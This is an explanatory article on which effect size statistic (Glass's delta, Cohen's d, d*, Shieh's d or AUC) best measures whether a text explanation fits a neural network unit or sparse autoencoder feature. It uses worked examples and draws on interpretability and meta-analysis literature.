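# Which effect size statistic should measure whether an explanation fits a model component

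## How an explanation is turned into two sets of activations

An effect size is a number that expresses how large a difference or an association is. Psychologists and medical researchers use effect sizes to report how much a treated group differed from an untreated one. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, use them to check whether a short text such as "dogs" correctly describes what makes one small part of a network active. They compare the part's output on inputs that match the text with its output on other inputs, and express the difference as a single number. Several statistics can be used for this, and which text scores best can depend on the statistic.

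The check matters because researchers now use language models to write explanations in bulk, and many are poor. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. To score each description, they had a model use it to predict the neuron's behaviour, then correlated the predictions with the real behaviour. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reports that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

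### Units, activations and explanations

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the layer before it. A unit is any part of the network that gives one number per input, called its activation. This broad definition follows *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025). The simplest unit is a single neuron, which is one entry in a layer's list. A channel of an image network, which detects the same pattern at every position in the picture, is also a unit, and so is a weighted sum of many neurons. Attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, are not units because each outputs a list of numbers.

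An evaluator may have to choose how to reduce a component's activations on an input to one number. In an image model, a channel produces a grid of values, one for each region of the image. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) averages the grid, which is reasonable, but a small mug in the corner of a photograph could activate the channel strongly in a few regions and still produce only a modest average. In a language model, a unit has a value at every token (a word or a fragment of one), so the evaluator can treat each token as an input or reduce a whole passage to one value.

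Neuron 504 in the output layer of ResNet18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, corresponds to the class "coffee mug", so its correct explanation is already known. Neurons in the hidden layers have no such label. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) describes one that at first seemed to detect pool tables. In the paper's method, a language model proposes a concept, an image generator makes pictures of it, and the network processes the pictures. The language model then sees the resulting scores and proposes another concept, and the process repeats. This produced "weightlifting", which activated the neuron more strongly than "pool table" did. A final summarizing step can broaden the explanation to something like "physical exercise". There is no known correct answer against which to check these three explanations.

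The second kind of unit is the sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature. A single neuron often activates on unrelated inputs, and the usual account is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts overlap. Researchers try to separate these concepts with an SAE, which is a kind of autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. According to the introduction of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), an SAE trained on a language model's activations finds a large number of directions, and any one activation pattern can be rebuilt from just a few of them. Each direction is an SAE feature, and its activation is zero on most inputs.

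*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows some of the documents that most strongly activate one such feature. They contain links to PDF files on arXiv, a server for research preprints, and the marks in the text fall on the slash just before the paper's number. "Links to arXiv papers", "web addresses" and "a slash after the letters pdf" all fit these documents. Only other inputs, such as links to other sites or slashes in ordinary prose, can distinguish between these explanations.

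An input-based explanation is a short text that says which inputs make a unit activate strongly. An output-based explanation says what the unit does to the network's output. Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish them by splitting the network at the unit's layer. The first half turns inputs into activations, and an input-based explanation approximates that half in words. An output-based explanation covers the second half. For the arXiv feature, it would say whether artificially raising its activation makes the model write more links. Oikarinen and colleagues consider the two kinds equally important, and Feldhus and Kopf regard tests that intervene on a unit as the most rigorous. The statistics discussed here evaluate only input-based explanations. They compare activations on two groups of inputs, so a unit could score very well on them even if it had no effect on the network's output.

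### Sorting the inputs

To test an explanation, the evaluator needs a concept set of inputs, such as photographs or sentences, that match it and a control set of inputs to compare them with. The evaluator runs the network on both sets and records the unit's activation for each input. This gives a list A1 of m activations for the concept set and a list A0 of n activations for the control set. Every effect size used for this purpose is computed only from these two lists.

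A toy example from Oikarinen and colleagues shows how changing the explanation changes the two sets, even though the neuron's activations stay the same. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron activates only on the first three, which are pets. Under the explanation "pet", those three pictures form the concept set and the other three form the control set. Under "dog", the cat moves to the control set, which then includes a high activation. Under "animal", all six pictures match, so there is no control set to compare against.

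Labels for the sorting come from three sources, and each has its own way of going wrong.

The evaluator can look up concept labels in annotated data. ImageNet labels each photograph with one class, and the Broden dataset labels individual pixels with the object, part, material or colour they belong to. Looking up a label takes almost no work, but it only works for concepts that someone has annotated, and no public image collection has labels for every phrase a language model might generate.

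A human or a model can also label each input by reading it and judging whether the explanation applies. With several human raters, Oikarinen and colleagues record the share who say yes and round it to 0 or 1. This method works for any explanation the rater can understand, but it is inefficient. Most concepts are rare, so the labeller would spend nearly all the time on inputs that do not match.

Evaluators therefore often choose the inputs by activation first and bring in the labeller afterwards. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used up to 50 text excerpts on which an SAE feature was active and 50 random ones on which it was not. One language model wrote a description of the feature, and a second model predicted from the description alone which excerpts would activate it. The paper also used a harder set of inactive excerpts, on which a closely related feature was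 active. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports a similar test in which five medical experts rated, on a four-point scale, whether a unit would activate on a given passage. Their averaged ratings were right for 27 of 30 passages, and all three errors were activations that the experts failed to predict. The 30 units came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the result probably overstates how well a typical explanation would do. Choosing inputs by activation also means that about half of them are active, whereas an SAE feature may be active on a tiny fraction of ordinary text.

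The remaining option is to generate new inputs. Kopf and colleagues do this in CoSy, a framework for scoring explanations of vision neurons. They insert the explanation into a prompt such as "realistic photo of a close up of [concept]", generate 50 images from it, and use these as the concept set. The controls are real photographs from the validation set of the dataset the network was trained on. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so m is 50 and n is a thousand times larger. Zaigrajew and colleagues use only five generated images per concept inside their loop.

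A network might respond differently to generated pictures than to real ones. Kopf and colleagues tested this on four image classifiers, taking 50 classes in each and comparing how the neuron for a class responded to generated and real pictures of it. The generated pictures activated the neurons slightly more, but the two ranges of activations overlapped widely. This is reassuring for explanations that name objects, such as mugs or submarines, but less so for ones like "white areas" or "similar patterns", which an image generator has trouble depicting. MILAN, one of the explanation methods they compared, tends to write explanations of that sort, and they think this likely accounts for much of its low scores. A low effect size can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, that it is too vague to picture, or that the generator depicts it badly, and one can't tell which from the effect size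 alone.

The control set is also flawed because it still contains pictures that match the explanation. This hardly matters for "coffee mug", since only 50 of the 50,000 ImageNet photographs belong to that class. When Kopf and colleagues repeated a check on neurons of known class with the matching class left out of the controls, the scores changed little. The problem is larger for "dogs" because more than a hundred of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are dog breeds. Over a tenth of the control photographs therefore show dogs, and a perfect dog neuron would have high activations in both sets. Oikarinen and colleagues note that a generated concept set leaves an unknown share of true matches unlabelled. One remedy they suggest is to have a model label all the inputs, including the controls.

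They also ask that the test inputs differ from the ones used to write the explanation. An explanation of the arXiv feature based on a handful of documents, for example, will naturally fit those documents.

### What the number is for

The p-value from a significance test on A1 and A0 does not measure the size of the difference between them, because it also depends on how many observations there are and how precise they are. *The ASA Statement on p values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2017) informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. That model usually assumes no difference between the groups, so a small p-value suggests that some difference exists.

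*Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* (Motulsky, 2014) gives an example of two groups with means of 10 and 12, each with a standard deviation of 5. With three observations per group, the p-value is 0.65, which most people would read as no evidence of a difference. With 300 per group and the same means and standard deviations, it is 0.000001. Differences of very different sizes can also give the same p-value. A difference of 2 between groups of 135 and a difference of 35 between groups of 3 can both give 0.001.

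The p-value's dependence on sample size is a practical problem for explanations because the evaluator decides how many pictures to generate. Generating 5,000 pictures of coffee mugs when 50 would be enough will usually shrink the p-value a great deal without changing how well the text fits the neuron. An effect size should stay about the same as the sample grows, while its estimate becomes more precise.

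Delacre, Lakens and colleagues write in *Why Hedges’ g∗s based on the non-pooled standard deviation should be reported* that researchers use effect sizes for interpretation, comparison and inference. Their paper is about psychology experiments, but each of these uses has a counterpart here.

Interpreting an effect size means judging whether the explanation is good. Delacre and colleagues warn that an effect size measures only magnitude, and that judging importance requires relating it to consequences. This applies to explanations of model units too. An engineer who wants to use an SAE feature to detect a certain kind of text needs it to stay inactive on nearly all other text, but a researcher looking for hypotheses can accept a much looser fit, so no cutoff on any scale will suit both.

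Comparison means judging whether one explanation is better than another. In psychology, it often means comparing one study with another or pooling many in a meta-analysis. In interpretability, the simplest case is comparing two candidate explanations of one unit, where the activations are on the same scale. Benchmarks also compare explanation methods across many units. One unit's activations may reach 5 and another's 500, so the raw values cannot simply be averaged together.

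Inference is used to judge whether the result could be due to chance. Five or fifty pictures are a sample, and another batch from the same prompt would give somewhat different activations. A confidence interval around the effect size shows how precise the estimate is and which values, possibly including zero, the data rule out. A statistic can serve one of these purposes well and another badly, which is a large part of why the choice is hard.

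### Two explanations for one unit

A small invented example makes the choice concrete. Ten control inputs and two rival explanations, with five matching inputs each, give these activations for a single unit:

| Inputs | Activations | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Control set | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 5 | 1 |
| Explanation A | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3 |
| Explanation B | 0, 0, 1, 4, 20 | 5 |

Which explanation fits the unit better?

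B fits better by mean activation, but one input supplies 20 of its total of 25, and two of its five inputs don't activate the unit at all. Every input for A activates the unit, though none does so very strongly. B may be too broad, like "dogs" for a unit that detects dalmatians, and the batch happened to include one dalmatian. A may describe something that merely tends to appear alongside the concept the unit detects.

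Part of the disagreement is about what an explanation should do. Kopf and colleagues assume that a good one describes an input that strongly activates the unit, so on their view the 20 counts strongly in B's favor. Oikarinen and colleagues want an explanation to distinguish inputs that cause high activation from those that do not, and B's two zeros are evidence that it fails to do this. Five inputs are also very few, and a sixth for B might give 0 or another 20.

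## Standardized mean differences and unequal variances

In the example above, the raw mean difference is 2 for explanation A and 4 for explanation B. Evaluators usually divide the raw difference by a standard deviation, which measures how widely a set of activations spreads around its mean, to get a standardized mean difference. This standard deviation, called the standardizer, can come from the control set, the concept set or a mixture of the two. In this example, the choice of standardizer determines which explanation gets the higher score.

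Dividing by a standard deviation removes the scale of measurement. If every activation of a unit were ten times larger, the raw mean difference would also be ten times larger, but the standardized difference would stay the same. *Geometric standardized mean difference and its application to meta-analysis* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that medical researchers divide for the same reason. Blood pressure is always measured in millimetres of mercury, so researchers can average raw differences from several studies directly. But two common depression questionnaires have different maximum scores, 63 on one and over 80 on some versions of the other, so a five-point difference on the first is not equivalent to a five-point difference on the second.

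### The d family

D is the raw mean difference, s₁ is the standard deviation of the concept set, and s₀ is the standard deviation of the control set. As before, m is the number of concept inputs and n is the number of control inputs.

The statistician Gene Glass proposed the first of these measures in 1976, and researchers soon used the approach to combine studies of psychotherapy and of class size. Glass's delta divides by the spread of the untreated group:

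Glass's delta = D / s₀

A delta of 1 means that the average treated patient ends up one standard deviation above the average untreated patient, using the standard deviation of the untreated group. For a unit, it means that the average activation on matching inputs is one control standard deviation above the average activation on control inputs.

Cohen's d uses both groups:

Cohen's d = D / √[((m − 1)s₁² + (n − 1)s₀²) / (m + n − 2)]

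The divisor is the pooled standard deviation. Pooling assumes that both groups have the same true variance (the square of the standard deviation). Under that assumption, both samples estimate the same variance, so combining them gives a more accurate estimate than either one alone. The larger sample gets more weight because it is more informative.

In small samples d comes out too large on average. Hedges derived a correction in 1981 that removes this bias and also makes the estimate less variable. A close approximation to Hedges' g is

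Hedges' g = d × (1 − 3 / (4(m + n) − 9))

The factor is 0.94 for the 15 inputs of the running example and practically 1 for tens of thousands of inputs. It depends only on the set sizes, so if two explanations have equally large sets, it shrinks their scores by the same proportion and cannot change which one scores higher.

Two other statistics drop the assumption of equal variances. The first, d*, takes the plain average of the two variances, however many inputs each set has:

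d* = D / √[(s₁² + s₀²) / 2]

Its small-sample correction gives g*. This correction depends on the variances as well as the set sizes, so it can differ between two explanations. The second is Shieh's d, which divides each variance by its group's share of all the inputs:

Shieh's d = D / √[s₁² / q₁ + s₀² / q₀], where q₁ = m / (m + n) and q₀ = n / (m + n)

Shieh's d is designed to match Welch's t-test, the standard significance test for two means with unequal variances. It equals Welch's t divided by the square root of the total number of inputs. When the groups have equal sizes and variances, it is exactly half of Cohen's d, so the two are not on the same scale.

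Shi and colleagues show that most of these proposals are versions of one formula, in which the standardizer is √[w·s₁² + (1 − w)·s₀²] and w is the weight on the concept set's variance. The weight is 0 for Glass's delta, one half for d*, and (m − 1) / (m + n − 2) for Cohen's d. *Effect sizes of the differences between means without assuming the variance equality* (Aoki, Ito and Shimada, 2019) gives a further version, in which w is n / (m + n). This weight increases with the number of control inputs, whereas the weight in Cohen's d decreases.

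Papers use the names d and g inconsistently. Aoki and colleagues write g for the uncorrected pooled statistic and d for the corrected one, the reverse of the usage here. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, complains that authors write "Cohen's d" however they calculated it. If a paper reports "d = 1.5" for an explanation without giving the formula, readers can't tell which statistic it used.

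### The score in CoSy

CoSy introduced this way of scoring text explanations, using generated images of the concept and natural images as controls. Kopf and colleagues presented it as the first automatic evaluation of free-form text explanations for vision neurons. They offer two scores for comparing A1 with A0. The AUC depends only on the order of the activations. The Mean Activation Difference is the mean of A1 minus the mean of A0, divided by the standard deviation of A0, which is Glass's delta under another name. Statisticians already use its abbreviation, MAD, for the median absolute deviation. The paper cites none of the work on effect sizes from psychology or meta-analysis, where researchers have disputed the choice of standardizer for decades.

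To check the scores, Kopf and colleagues took 50 output neurons from each of four ImageNet classifiers and scored each neuron twice, once with images of its own class and once with images of a randomly chosen class. They then repeated the test after removing the neuron's own class from the control photographs. The average control-standardized differences were:

| Network | True label | Random label | True label, own class removed from controls |
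|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 6.46 | −0.11 | 6.59 |
| DenseNet161 | 7.11 | −0.19 | 7.33 |
| GoogLeNet | 7.74 | −0.06 | 8.01 |
| ViT-B/16 | 13.12 | 0.09 | 14.70 |

The true labels score far above the random ones in every network, so the pipeline works at a basic level. But the test is easy, because a random class out of 1,000 is usually nothing like the right one. An evaluator more often has to choose between similar classes such as "coffee mug" and "cup".

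The last column shows that removing a class's photographs, only 50 of the 50,000 controls, raises the average for ViT-B/16 from 13.12 to 14.70. This happens because variance depends on squared distances from the mean, so a photograph 14.7 standard deviations above the mean contributes as much as 216 photographs at a distance of one standard deviation. If one photograph in a thousand is that far above the mean, the control variance rises by about 22 percent and the standard deviation by about 10 percent, which lowers a score of 14.7 to about 13.3. The same calculation lowers ResNet18's score from 6.59 to 6.45, almost exactly the value that Kopf and colleagues measured.

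The score therefore has a ceiling. Suppose a share p of the control inputs match the explanation and activate the unit as strongly, on average, as the concept set does. The gap between those inputs and the rest increases the control set's standard deviation, so the control-standardized difference cannot exceed √((1 − p) / p). For "coffee mug", with p at 0.001, the ceiling is about 32 and hardly matters. For "dogs", which matches more than a tenth of ImageNet's photographs, it is below 3. A perfect dog neuron would score less than half the average for ResNet18's class neurons, purely because dogs are common in the control set.

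### Why "small, medium and large" do not carry over

The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested reading a d of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, and many researchers still do. Lakens calls these values arbitrary and would use them only when a finding is so new that there is nothing to compare it with. A treatment that reliably reduced suicide rates would matter a great deal even with a d of 0.1. Cohen's benchmarks for d also don't match his benchmarks for correlations. McGrath and Meyer point out in *When Effect Sizes Disagree* that, with groups of equal size, a d of 0.8 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.37, while Cohen's usual benchmark for a large correlation is 0.50.

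The CoSy check is enough to rule out Cohen's benchmarks for judging explanations of units. Correct labels had average scores 8 to 16 times Cohen's threshold of 0.8 for a "large" effect. Random labels averaged about zero, but their scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.79 on ResNet18 and 1.10 on ViT-B/16. If those scores roughly follow a normal curve, about one in eight random labels on ResNet18 and one in four on ViT-B/16 would count as "large".

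Lakens advises comparing an effect with other effects of the same kind, which an evaluator of explanations can do with little computation. Scoring a few hundred random explanations on the same unit gives the typical score of a wrong answer, and scoring a true label, where one exists, gives the score of a right one. An evaluator should check these reference values before applying them to another network. With correct labels in both cases, ViT-B/16 scored about twice as high as ResNet18, yet its average AUC was 0.99 against 0.98, so the neurons separated their class from the rest almost equally well. Jung and Aloe (2025), in *Standardized Mean Differences*, warn that in meta-analysis these statistics are highly sensitive to the sample variability used to standardize them. The same probably applies here, since a network whose neurons vary little on ordinary photographs will get high scores because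 the divisor is small.

### One pair of explanations, two verdicts

In the running example, the standard deviation is 1.56 for the control set, 0.71 for explanation A's five activations (2, 3, 3, 3, 4), and 8.54 for explanation B's five (0, 0, 1, 4, 20). The scores are as follows.

| Statistic | Standardizer for A | Standardizer for B | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control-standardized difference | 1.56 | 1.56 | 1.28 | 2.56 |
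| Cohen's d (pooled) | 1.36 | 4.91 | 1.47 | 0.81 |
| d* | 1.21 | 6.14 | 1.65 | 0.65 |
| Shieh's d | 2.27 | 14.92 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

B scores higher on the control-standardized difference and lower on the other three. The activation of 20 raises B's mean, which increases the numerator of every statistic. It also raises B's standard deviation, which increases every divisor except that of the control-standardized difference. The small-sample correction widens the gap between the two explanations on d*, because B's variance comes almost entirely from five inputs and is therefore an imprecise estimate. After correction, g* is about 1.54 for A and about 0.53 for B.

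B's control-standardized difference is exactly twice A's, just as its raw mean difference is, because both scores subtract the same control mean and divide by the same s₀. As long as the control set stays fixed, the control-standardized difference ranks the explanations of one unit only by their mean activation, and the spread of the matching inputs has no effect. Dividing by s₀ matters only when the evaluator compares or averages scores across units.

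In Shi and colleagues' general formula, a small weight w on the concept set is enough to reverse the order for these activations. B scores higher only when w is below about 9 percent. Cohen's d uses a weight of 31 percent here because 5 of the 15 inputs belong to the concept set.

### Set sizes inside the standardizer

That 31 percent depends on how many inputs the evaluator chose to use. With CoSy's 50 generated images and 50,000 photographs, w falls to about 0.1 percent. If the same means and standard deviations came from sets of those sizes, Cohen's d would be 1.28 for A and 2.52 for B. The ranking of A and B would reverse, even though the unit and the explanations were the same.

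A simpler case isolates the effect. Let the mean difference be 2, the control standard deviation 1 and the concept standard deviation 5.

| Statistic | 50 concept and 50,000 control inputs | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Control-standardized difference | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Cohen's d (pooled) | 1.98 | 0.55 |
| d* | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Aoki and colleagues' version, uncorrected | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Shieh's d | 0.01 | 0.28 |

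Cohen's d is nearly identical to the control-standardized difference when the control set is much larger than the concept set, and it equals d* when the sets are the same size. In the first case, an evaluator who switched from CoSy's score to Cohen's d to account for the concept set's spread would see almost no change and might wrongly conclude that the spread doesn't matter.

Aoki and colleagues explain that when the variances are equal, the pooled statistic estimates the same quantity whatever the sample sizes. When the variances are unequal, it estimates a different quantity for each ratio of sample sizes, and larger samples do not correct this. Delacre and colleagues describe the pooled statistic as too small when the larger group has the larger variance and too large when the smaller group does. It is often too large for a broad or mistaken explanation tested on 50 images against 50,000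 photographs, because the 50 images often produce the larger variance.

The versions from Shieh and from Aoki and colleagues were meant for unequal variances, but they also depend on the ratio of the set sizes. Aoki and colleagues acknowledge that two values of their statistic are strictly comparable only when that ratio is the same. The psychologist Geoff Cumming raised the same objection to Shieh's d, and the bottom row of the table supports it. A statistic that falls from 0.28 to 0.01 because someone added control photographs is hard to interpret as a property of the explanation. Only the control-standardized difference and d* do not depend on the ratio.

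According to Delacre and colleagues, the assumption of equal variances is rarely realistic in psychology. One reason, given in *Robust Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals for Standardized Mean Difference*, is that a treatment may help some people much more than others and so change the spread along with the mean. Similarly, an explanation that is too broad, like "dogs" for a dalmatian unit, widens the spread of activations in the concept set, because only a few of the matching pictures activate the unit strongly. An accurate explanation can also produce unequal variances, because activations often vary more where they are higher.

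Grissom and Kim reviewed the problem for psychologists in 2001, and Delacre and colleagues cite their review on both sides of the question. Grissom and Kim regard the pooled standard deviation as the best choice when variances are equal and advise against it when they are not. But they also object to replacing it with d*, which uses the average of the two variances, because the average of unequal variances describes neither group. It belongs to an artificial population that nobody has sampled, so in a statement like "the means are half a standard deviation apart", the standard deviation is not the spread of any real group.

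### What simulations found

Delacre and colleagues tested the statistics on simulated data with known true values. They compared five estimators, all corrected for small samples: the pooled statistic (Hedges' g), g*, Shieh's estimator, and two versions of Glass's delta, each dividing by a different group's standard deviation. They generated 100,000 datasets for each of 1,008 scenarios. The groups had 20, 50 or 100 members each, in every combination, and their true means differed by 1, 2, 3 or 4. One group always had a standard deviation of 1, and the other's ranged from 0.1 to 10.

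A quarter of the scenarios used normal distributions. The rest used distributions meant to be as far from normal as those in real research, based on an earlier survey of 1,567 distributions from published psychology and education studies. Their kurtosis, which reflects how heavy the tails are, was 95.75, the survey's 99th percentile; a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 0. They had either no skew, a moderate left skew (−2.08) or a strong right skew (6.32). In a right-skewed distribution, most values are low and a few are very high, as with the activations of many units.

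They judged each estimator by its bias (how far its estimates lie from the truth on average) and its variance (how much the estimates scatter from one sample to the next). They expressed both relative to the true effect so that a statistic on a smaller scale would gain no advantage. They also checked whether the estimates improve as the samples grow.

With normal data, every estimator was nearly unbiased. The differences appeared once the data departed from normality:

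- When the groups had equal variances and equal sizes, Hedges' g, g* and Shieh's statistic performed about equally well, and Glass's delta was worse on both bias and variance.
- When the variances were equal but the sizes were not, Hedges' g did best. The estimates from g* still improved with more data, while those from Shieh's statistic could get worse if the added data made the sizes more unequal.
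- When the variances differed, Glass's delta was sometimes better than g* and Shieh's statistic and sometimes much worse.

Delacre and colleagues left Hedges' g out of the comparison for unequal variances. Its bias looked small there only because the quantity it estimates changes with the pooled standard deviation, so comparing the estimate with that quantity cannot reveal the distortion. They recommend g* as the default because it doesn't assume equal variances, improves with more data, and estimates the same true value at any ratio of group sizes.

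Skewed data explain much of the erratic behaviour of Glass's delta. Suppose the data are skewed to the right and a small control sample includes one extreme value. That value raises both the control mean, which shrinks the mean difference, and the control standard deviation, by which the difference is divided. Both changes lower the estimate. If the sample includes no extreme value, both errors reverse and the estimate is too high. An extreme value in the treated group raises both the mean difference and that group's standard deviation, so dividing by the treated group's standard deviation partly cancels the error. Delacre and colleagues found that an estimator is less biased and less variable when its standardizer rises and falls with the mean difference. For units with right-skewed activations, the control standard deviation rises as the mean difference falls.

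A test with 50 active and 50 inactive text excerpts falls within the range of the simulations, so the warning about Glass's delta should be taken seriously there. CoSy falls far outside that range, because the largest simulated group had 100 members and the most unequal pair had a ratio of five to one, compared with a thousand to one in CoSy. According to Delacre and colleagues, the bias of Glass's delta depends only on the size of the control group, so adding controls reduces it. With 50,000 controls, s₀ hardly varies from sample to sample, and both the bias and the double error from extreme values should be very small unless the tails are extremely heavy.

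Precision is no reason to prefer d* in that design, according to the formulas that Delacre and colleagues tabulate for normal data. In the case with standard deviations of 1 and 5, and 50 concept inputs against 50,000 controls, the standard error is about 35 percent of the true value for the control-standardized difference and about 37 percent for d*. Both are imprecise because the concept mean is estimated from only 50 widely scattered activations.

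Delacre and colleagues chose extreme conditions and expected none of the estimators to be robust in them. Their results show only which estimator is least affected, and even that one may be very inaccurate for a unit with very heavy tails.

### The case for the control set's standard deviation

The traditional argument for Glass's delta is that a treatment cannot affect the spread of scores among people who did not receive it. Lakens therefore recommends it when an experiment may have changed the standard deviation as well as the mean. The argument is at least as strong in CoSy. The control photographs exist before anyone writes an explanation, and no explanation can change how the unit responds to them, so every candidate explanation for a given unit is measured against the same control standard deviation.

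That advantage disappears if the control set consists of all the inputs that don't match the explanation. In the earlier toy example, the explanation "dog" puts the cat in the control set, which raises both the control mean and the control standard deviation. The mean differences for different explanations are then divided by different standard deviations, so the traditional argument no longer applies. Labelled datasets usually produce control sets of this kind.

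A second argument for the control-standardized difference has no counterpart in psychology. The spread of a set of generated images depends on the image generator as well as the explanation. Kopf and colleagues measured how similar the generated pictures of one concept are to each other, on a scale where 1 means identical. With the same close-up prompt, pictures of ImageNet classes averaged 0.89 from Stable Diffusion XL and 0.94 from Stable Cascade. More uniform pictures will probably produce more uniform activations, although Kopf and colleagues did not test this. If so, d* would give an explanation a higher score just because the generator's pictures vary less. The control-standardized difference avoids this problem because it uses only the mean of the generated set.

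Some criticisms of Glass's delta are stronger than others. In a 2006 footnote, McGrath and Meyer exclude it from their comparison because it is "generally considered inferior", citing a textbook on meta-analysis. They also state there that they consider only formulas that assume equal variances. Under that assumption, estimating the standard deviation from only one group wastes data, and simulations by Delacre and colleagues support this. But the footnote has little bearing on the cases at issue here, where the variances differ.

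Another complaint is that it may be unclear which group is the control, and the choice changes the score. The control is obvious in the usual CoSy test, but less so when Kopf and colleagues use the same score to compare generated and real pictures of the same class, because either set could provide the standardizer. There can also be several possible control sets. A researcher testing "spaniels" might use all of ImageNet, only animals or only other dogs, and the unit's standard deviation will differ on each, so two published scores are comparable only if they use the same controls.

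The most important criticism here is that the statistic ignores how the matching inputs vary. Shi and colleagues list this as a limitation of any standardizer taken from a single group. According to Hopkins and Rowlands (2024), a standardized difference should be large when the two groups' values hardly overlap. B's score of 2.56 suggests little overlap, but its two zeros match the most common value among the controls.

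Switching to d* corrects the error with B but introduces another. Suppose a third explanation, C, has five matching inputs with activations of 6, 8, 12, 24 and 50. All five exceed every control activation and every activation for A, so by any reasonable standard C fits the unit better than A does. C's control-standardized difference is 12.15, far above A's 1.28, but its d* is only 1.47, below A's 1.65. d* penalizes C for the variation in its activations, even though they range only from high to very high. Cohen's d happens to put the three in a sensible order at these set sizes (1.87 for C, 1.47 for A and 0.81 for B), but with 50,000 controls it would behave like the control-standardized difference and put B above A.

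Shi and colleagues propose a compromise that multiplies the two standard deviations instead of averaging the variances. With equal weights, the standardizer is √(s₁ × s₀), which a single very large variance affects less. The scores are then 3.57 for C, 1.90 for A and 1.09 for B. This order is again sensible, and it does not change with the set sizes. Shi and colleagues tested the statistic on simulated data and a medical meta-analysis, and recommend that researchers use knowledge of their own field to choose between it and the older versions. However, it does not work for every unit. If B's activations were ten times larger (0, 0, 10, 40 and 200), the unit would still not activate on two of its five inputs, but its score would rise to 4.24, the highest of all. A standard deviation measures how far activations lie from their mean, not whether they lie above or below the controls, so no choice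 of standardizer can reliably distinguish B's kind of variation from C's.

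## Rank-based scores

The AUC distinguishes B from C more directly. If every matching input is paired with every control input, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the matching input activates the unit more strongly, with ties counted as half. C's activations (6, 8, 12, 24, 50) exceed every control activation, so C scores 1, the maximum. A's (2, 3, 3, 3, 4) score 0.89 and B's (0, 0, 1, 4, 20) score 0.61. Multiplying B's activations by ten put B ahead of the other two on Shi and colleagues' compromise, but it raises B's AUC only to 0.70.

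### Counting pairs

With m concept inputs and n control inputs there are mn pairs. If # stands for the number of pairs that meet a condition,

AUC = [#(A1 > A0) + ½ · #(A1 = A0)] / mn

For B, the count against the ten control activations (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 5) goes like this:

| Activation in B | Controls below it | Controls equal to it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
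| 1 | 5 | 3 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The total is 30.5 points out of 50, or 0.61. Dividing each input's points by ten gives its position among the controls as a fraction (0.25, 0.25, 0.65, 0.90 and 1), and the AUC is the average of these positions. A single input can therefore add at most 1/m to the AUC. The activation of 20 scores ten points, and an activation of 6 or 6,000 would score the same.

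CoSy's 50 generated images and 50,000 photographs make 2.5 million pairs, and sorting is faster than comparing them all. The evaluator merges the two lists, ranks the activations from lowest to highest, and gives tied activations the average of the ranks they occupy. If R is the sum of the concept set's ranks, then

U = R − m(m + 1)/2 and AUC = U / mn

The subtracted term is the rank sum the concept set would have if it held the m lowest ranks. For explanation A, R is 59.5 and the term is 15, so U is 44.5 and the AUC is 44.5/50 = 0.89. U is the statistic of the Mann-Whitney test, a standard significance test for comparing two groups.

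AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Inputs with activations above a threshold are guessed to match the explanation. As the threshold is lowered, the curve plots the share of the concept set above it against the share of the control set above it. Each time the threshold passes one of the n control inputs, the curve moves right by 1/n, at a height equal to the share of concept inputs above that control. The strips under these steps add up to the share of concept-control pairs in which the concept input has the higher activation. Where concept and control inputs tie, the curve rises diagonally, and the triangle under the diagonal counts each tied pair as half.

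Psychologists call the same quantity the probability of superiority. McGraw and Wong introduced it to them in 1992 as a "common language" effect size, one that readers could understand without knowing what a standard deviation is. Their example was that a randomly chosen American man is taller than a randomly chosen woman 92 percent of the time. They calculated this from the means and standard deviations, assuming normal distributions. In 1993 Cliff proposed a statistic that needs no such assumption because it only counts pairs:

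Cliff's delta = [#(A1 > A0) − #(A1 < A0)] / mn = 2 · AUC − 1

The second equality holds because wins, ties and losses, as fractions of all the pairs, add up to 1. Doubling AUC, which is the wins plus half the ties, and subtracting 1 therefore leaves the wins minus the losses. Delta runs from −1 to 1 and is 0.78 for A and 0.22 for B. It always ranks explanations in the same order as AUC.

In *A Critique and Improvement of the CL Common Language Effect Size Statistics*, Vargha and Delaney (2000) then proposed the half-credit version for any data that can be ordered and named it A. According to Ruscio and Gera (2013), in *Generalizations and Extensions of the Probability of Superiority Effect Size Estimator*, Ruscio adopted the name in 2008 to stress the connection with the ROC curve. In medicine, *Probabilistic index* (2006) similarly argued for using a probability because the usual effect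 sizes are in statistical rather than clinically useful terms.

### Changing the activation scale

In *The Receiver Operating Characteristic Area Under the Curve (or Mean Ridit)*, Smithson lists as one of AUC's advantages that order-preserving transformations leave it unchanged. Let g be a strictly increasing function, such as the square root for activations of zero or more, and apply it to both sets. If a is greater than b, g(a) is greater than g(b), and if a equals b, g(a) equals g(b). Every pair therefore keeps its result, and the count stays the same.

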